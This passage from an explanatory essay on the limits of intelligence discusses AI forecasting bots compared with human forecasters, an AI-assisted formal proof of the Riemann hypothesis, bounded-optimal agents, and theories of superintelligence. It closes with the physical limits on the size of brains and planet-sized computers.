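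Comparing forecasters on the same questions avoids part of this problem. The *p*(1 − *p*) term is the same for everyone, so the difference in expected scores depends only on how far each forecaster's probabilities are from the true ones. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of its professional forecasters, the Pros, with a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, in this way. It uses a different scoring formula, but the logic is the same. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's points per question, where zero means that the teams did equally well.

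| Season | Bot team against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. But four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

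We would expect nearly equal scores if both teams were close to the limit, but also if the bots had just caught up with people and were about to overtake them. We may be able to tell which from later seasons. If better models open up a clear lead, the Pros weren't at the limit, but if the scores stay equal through several generations of better models, the remaining error may be mostly chance.

Other contests have had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was in first place in the Summer Metaculus Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported much the same result on the institute's own test.

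Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questions how much the ForecastBench result means. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the current market price, which is itself a forecast. Of the 527 forecasters with enough settled questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were given. About 26 would pass an ordinary one-in-twenty test by luck, and after Dominus allowed for the number tested, none reliably beat the price. The two that came closest were a bot and the superforecasters' median. Market prices may therefore be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, or all these forecasters may lack the same information.

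### The Riemann hypothesis

Chance doesn't limit mathematics in this way. A theorem that someone has proved stays proved, and there is always another problem to try.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis since Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns how the primes are spread among the whole numbers, and implies that the count of primes up to any number *x* differs from a simple prediction by at most roughly the square root of *x*.

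*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem, but he says "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, not of what Claude could have done alone.

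Hardly anyone expected it so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had put the date at around 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that some of their predictions were probably out of date. Claude itself put the chance at 0.05% when asked about a 40-day window.

### Grading work that nobody could have produced

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes some time by hand, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. Computer-checked proofs make checking easier in a similar way. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The steps are so small that a program can check each one, and this doesn't require understanding why the proof works.

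Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for such proofs. Reading one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof in about a day. According to Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it met four conditions:

- *The statement is correct.* Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
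- *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- *The proof is valid.* Several independently written checkers accepted it.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement says what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean accidentally allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Other statements are much harder to check. One recent theorem about finite groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

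The checkers can also have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became good at finding them during 2026. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. This checker was one of several that accepted Alpöge's proof.

Outside mathematicians repeated the checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found no errors in the original proof or in a 76,000-line version that Anthropic staff and Claude wrote a few days later. His 265-page draft explanation for human readers still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Computers had therefore checked the proof before people could fully follow it. Formal proof is thus useful for testing reasoning above the human level, but only on problems whose answers a computer can check.

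### What a count of solved problems leaves out

Six weeks before Alpöge's proof, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, and another 27% covered special cases. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

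Some of the solutions are good evidence of abstract reasoning. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. People invented the technique, but the model was able to apply it in two new places, solving problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be.

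The count of 372 is harder to interpret. It is about 9% of the problems, whereas the success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%. OpenAI's models had presumably not become five times worse, so the rate must depend heavily on the choice of problems. Counting what the model proved also takes care, because Xena found that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries.

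A count of solved problems also treats unequal results as equal. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in the count of primes up to *x* to roughly *x* to the power 7/8. The mathematician Tim Santens had considered such a result "complete science fiction". For primes up to 10¹⁶, it allows an error of about 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis allows about 10⁸. Alpöge's theorem implies this weaker form, but a list of solved problems would count each once.

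A score of 4,000 is not a maximum either. Every question on FrontierMath has a known answer, but some of OpenAI's open problems may have no proof from the usual axioms. No one knows how many of the rest a perfect reasoner would solve with three hours for each.

A test made up of open problems also understates human ability, because it leaves out everything people have already solved, so their score is zero by construction. A machine weaker than mathematicians overall, but with different strengths, could still solve some of the problems. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. As Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, people had named it in advance as a sign of very capable AI, more often than any other problem, so nobody picked it after seeing that a machine found it easy.

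This proof shows that the level mathematicians had reached by 2026 was not the limit of mathematical reasoning, but not that people could never have proved the hypothesis without AI. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo has a 940-page manuscript on a different route to the hypothesis, though he says it is far from ready.

Room above human performance doesn't show how far away a limit might be. A much better checkers program would still only draw against perfect play, whereas a much better mathematician could move on to the next problem. Some mathematical searches do end, but nobody has proved a comparable limit for mathematics as a whole.

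## What a maximal intelligence would look like

AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but no computer can run it. Other writers have tried to describe the best mind that could actually exist. They disagree about whether it would differ from a human mind only in speed and memory, or would also understand things people never could.

### The best program for a given machine

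A chess program that followed every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock, as Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They therefore look for the best program instead of the best choices.

Let V(*l*, M, E) be the score that program *l* can expect when it runs on machine M, averaged over a set of tasks E. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs

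*l*ₒₚₜ = the program *l* in L(M) with the highest V(*l*, M, E),

where L(M) is the set of all programs that M can run. A perfectly rational agent would instead have the best of all possible behaviours, including those that no program could produce in time.

A real machine can reach this maximum. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must play the best chess under tournament rules, although nobody knows which.

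Russell and Subramanian's main example is a mail sorter, which has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three rules for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds on a standard machine and get 20%, 50% and 70% of addresses right. If a new letter arrives every six seconds, the best program depends on the machine's speed.

| Machine | Time for each rule | Best rule that finishes | Letters sorted correctly |
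|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 4, 10 and 14 seconds | First | 20% |
| Standard | 2, 5 and 7 seconds | Second | 50% |
| Double speed | 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds | Third | 70% |

With a fixed deadline, the best program built from such rules provably runs the most accurate rule that finishes in time. If letters arrive irregularly, running a quick rule before a slower one can help, because the sorter then has an answer ready. In one test, the best sequence of rules did about 7% better than the best single rule on the same hardware.

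Finding the best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it does at least as well on complex tasks as any program could on the original machine. One program can meet this standard whatever the deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If the real deadline is *t* seconds, the first program in the series designed for at least *t* is designed for less than 2*t*, and running the series through that program takes less than 4*t*. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes that program before the real deadline.

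The best agent depends less on the deadline than one might expect, but it still depends on the machine. A faster machine can run a slower one's best program, pausing to match its timing, so its own best program is at least as good. There is no best agent overall unless something limits the machines. Lloyd's physical limits cap how much computing a kilogram of matter can do, but adding a second kilogram raises the cap.

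### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could understand things that people can't. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suspects that parts of reality are beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something no automation could supply, he argues, the world can't be explained, and he considers believing this no better than believing in the supernatural.

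Deutsch's argument starts from universal computation, the ability of a computer with enough memory and time to run any algorithm. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, he said that brains are universal in the same sense, so their hardware limits them only in speed and memory, and people can add more of both. Specialised hardware doesn't change this, because if mathematical insight depended on a special region of the brain, an artificial device could compute that region's signals and replace it.

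The main objection is that carrying out a program is different from understanding what it does. Suppose an AI model does a trillion arithmetic operations to produce each word, and a person works through them by hand at one per second. The first word would take almost 32,000 years, and the person still wouldn't know why the model produced it. One commenter in the online discussion says that in kindergarten he could have learned every operation a computer performs, but wouldn't have known why he was performing them.

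Deutsch's remarks about apes support this objection. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone changed it in enough detail at the level of neurons. Apes still don't understand quantum theory, so a brain that could run the right program isn't enough. Deutsch's case therefore depends on the claim that software gains the ability to explain things in a single jump, and that human minds have already made it. He allows in his book that there could be other levels of universality, and only tentatively assumes that there aren't. A counterexample would also be hard to find, because nobody can list the ideas that people are unable to think of.

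Another commenter argues that a finite memory limits which theories a brain can hold, and that this is a limit in kind. Writing things down helps, but only if the reader can make sense of them a few at a time. Connecting extra memory so closely to the brain that it takes part in thinking might work better, and the commenter who mentioned kindergarten accepts that someone augmented this way could come to understand anything. Hutter expects the artificial part of such a person to become dominant and eventually make the biological brain superfluous. People might then become minds of a new kind, but this is a weaker claim than Deutsch's, which is that they already have the most general kind.

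Patel objected that people differ too much. More than a fifth of American adults are at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they lack the right culture and motivation, much as an English speaker may never want to learn Mandarin enough to do it. Patel countered that identical twins raised apart have similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suspects that some unmeasured similarity in how adults treat the twins could explain this. Patel's explanation is simpler, but even if it is right, it shows only that some people can't understand what others can. Deutsch could still be right that everything can be understood by at least some people.

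### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways of surpassing people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his 2014 book, summarises them:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a person can do, but faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, though it isn't necessarily better or faster at the tasks they can do.

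A group of people can't always match one person who thinks faster. Suppose a project takes one person 100 hours. Half the work can be divided, and the other half is a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Ten people need 50 hours for the chain and 5 for the rest, or 55 in all, and no number of people could finish in less than 50. One person who thinks ten times as fast needs only 10 hours.

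Hutter argues that speed alone isn't intelligence. If an agent and everything around it run twice as fast, the agent does exactly what it would have done before. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and make better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much it can get from the same information. He adds that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Walsh, adapting an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, similarly argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

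Doubling the speed of the standard machine raised the mail sorter's accuracy from 50% to 70%, because the sorter already had a better rule but lacked the time to run it. A machine a thousand times faster would still give 70% until someone wrote a fourth rule. Programs that search for new rules can use extra speed to find better ones, but Hutter notes that many learning programs level off below the best possible result however much computing they get.

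Superior quality is harder to define. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, give Bostrom's definition as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which doesn't specify what the qualitative difference is. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026 is a possible test case, because computers checked it before people could fully follow it. If mathematicians come to understand all of it, the proof will fit Deutsch's view that machines are ahead only in speed and memory. A proof that mathematicians still couldn't understand after a century of trying would support Bostrom's view, although Deutsch could always reply that they needed more time.

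Bostrom also argues that there is plenty of room above human intelligence. On organism.earth's page *All quotes from Nick Bostrom*, he calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". If a civilisation begins as soon as some species is clever enough to start one, the first species to do so will be only just clever enough. This is a good reason to doubt that humans are at the top of the range, but it doesn't establish how far the range extends. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit, or that any limit must be far above it.

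### More concepts

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram suggests that a better mind might have more concepts. He starts from *computational irreducibility*, the idea that for many systems, the only general way to find out what they will do is to follow every step. A clock, by contrast, can be predicted without watching it. After 1,000 hours, its hour hand will be four hours further on, because 1,000 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 4. Wolfram holds that even irreducible systems contain infinitely many regularities that allow shortcuts. In his account, brains work by finding some of these regularities, and a concept such as "rock" or "big cat" is a way of using one.

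Human languages have about 30,000 common words. Wolfram expects that a much bigger brain could handle far more concepts, follow more deeply nested sentences and connect fields that no single person knows well enough to compare. It might also control more things at once. People learned to fly helicopters, for example, but couldn't manage quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the flying.

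Wolfram's view of minds is nearly the opposite of Deutsch's. He agrees that many systems, including many natural ones, are capable of universal computation, but he doesn't think it is what brains do. In his view, a brain reduces a large amount of information to a small stream of decisions. People can use a computer to run a calculation their brains couldn't, but they will still notice only certain features of the result.

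In Wolfram's account, there is no best possible mind. A finite brain can use only some of the shortcuts, and different sequences of discoveries lead to different abstractions, so two enormous minds might have little in common. Wolfram thinks that a mind that included every possible computation would no longer be a mind like ours, because it would have no single line of thought and no reason to prefer one action to another.

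Much of this is speculation. Wolfram notes that artificial neural networks can already contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no name in any language. But he leaves open whether they are useful in general or only at one particular place in the network. Researchers could test this by checking whether a network can apply such a concept to a new kind of problem. If most of the concepts are useless elsewhere, having more of them wouldn't mean better abstract reasoning.

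### Abilities that trade off

Wolfram expects a bigger brain to have disadvantages too. A language with millions of words would be quicker to use but slower to learn, and its speakers would find it harder to adjust meaning slightly by changing a word or two in a phrase. Larger brains would probably also take longer to decide, because they would have more information to process.

Animand human brains already show trade-offs between size, speed and energy use. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that the human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest. In a larger brain, signals have further to travel along the axons, the fibres that connect nerve cells. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%. Wiring also takes up a growing share of the brain as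 brains get larger.

Making axons thinner would save space and energy, but thin axons are unreliable. An axon sends a signal when tiny gates in its surface open, and heat alone can open a gate. A thick axon has so many gates that one opening by mistake hardly matters. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

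If every possible mind faces trade-offs like these, there may be no single most intelligent one. Nobody could be both the world's best marathon runner and its best sumo wrestler, because one needs a light body and the other a heavy one. There might also be a large set of minds that can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another. Choosing the best of them would require deciding how much each ability matters, as Russell and Subramanian do when they fix the set of tasks.

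Trade-offs prevent a mind from improving at everything at once only if its design is already the best possible. An unfit person can get better at both running and wrestling, and brain evolution has sometimes produced a similar improvement. In rodents, doubling the brain's mass adds only about 60% more nerve cells, because the cells get bigger too. Most primate nerve cells stay small, so doubling the mass roughly doubles their number, and signals travel shorter distances. A rodent with as many nerve cells as a person would need a 45-kilogram brain. A machine could therefore surpass people in every ability, even if no machine could be the best possible in all of them.

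The limits in Scientific American's report apply to nerve cells. They may mean that human brains have little room to evolve further, but a machine doesn't have to use axons.

### How large a single mind can be

Light travels three million times faster than nerve signals, which move at about 100 metres per second, but a large enough machine would still have long delays. A signal at the speed of light needs about 43 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth. A processor running at a billion cycles per second completes 43 million cycles in that time.

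Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the problem with the ratio

S = length/(signal speed × cycle time).

For a human brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a cycle time of a thousandth of a second. This gives S = 1, which means a signal crosses the brain in about one cycle. A machine that used light could keep the same ratio up to the following sizes.

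| Cycle time | Largest size with S = 1 |
|---|---|
| A thousandth of a second, as in the brain | 300 km |
| A billionth of a second | 30 cm |
| A millionth of a billionth of a second | 0.0003 mm |

The faster a mind's parts work, the smaller it has to be for them to stay synchronized. It can be larger if the parts don't all have to stay synchronized with each other. A human mind acts as a whole only over a tenth of a second or more, so Sandberg estimates that a similar mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across.

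Larger minds might remain unified through a hierarchy in which fast local parts would handle most tasks and slower central ones would intervene when needed. Human brains work somewhat like this, since people often react before they are aware of it, yet experience themselves as a single mind. But as delays between the parts grow, such a system becomes more like Bostrom's collective superintelligence. It would do well on work that its parts could do separately, but gain little on long chains of dependent steps unless one small part could do the whole chain alone.

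Writers on the subject call planet-sized computers *Jupiter brains*. Sandberg's design for one, named Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Nearly all of it is wiring, and the processors would form a layer only 1.35 kilometres thick around the cables. If the radius doubles, both the processors and the long connections increase eightfold in number, but each connection is also twice as long, so the amount of long-distance wiring increases 16-fold.

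Heat is an even tighter limit. Sandberg's later essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a sphere of radius R that produces P watts per cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface. It produces 4πR³P/3 watts and can radiate 4πR²σT⁴, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting the two equal gives the largest possible radius:

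R = 3σT⁴/P.

Ordinary matter melts above about 3,600 kelvin. Even at that temperature, a solid ball of processors producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre could have a radius of only 29 centimetres. At the much lower heat output of brain tissue, the maximum radius is about 2 kilometres. Pumping coolant to external radiators would allow a larger machine, but the pipes would take up space and lengthen the signal paths.

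Running more slowly also reduces the heat. In one of the essay's examples, processors running at 3% of full speed give off a thousandth as much heat, so the sphere can be 1,000 times wider and do about 30 million times as much computing in total. But signals take 1,000 times as long to cross it, while each step takes only about 30 times as long, so each part completes about 30 times as many steps while waiting for a signal from the far side. The essay concludes that a planet-sized computer would have to use reversible computing, which can avoid most of the heat, or consist mostly of storage.
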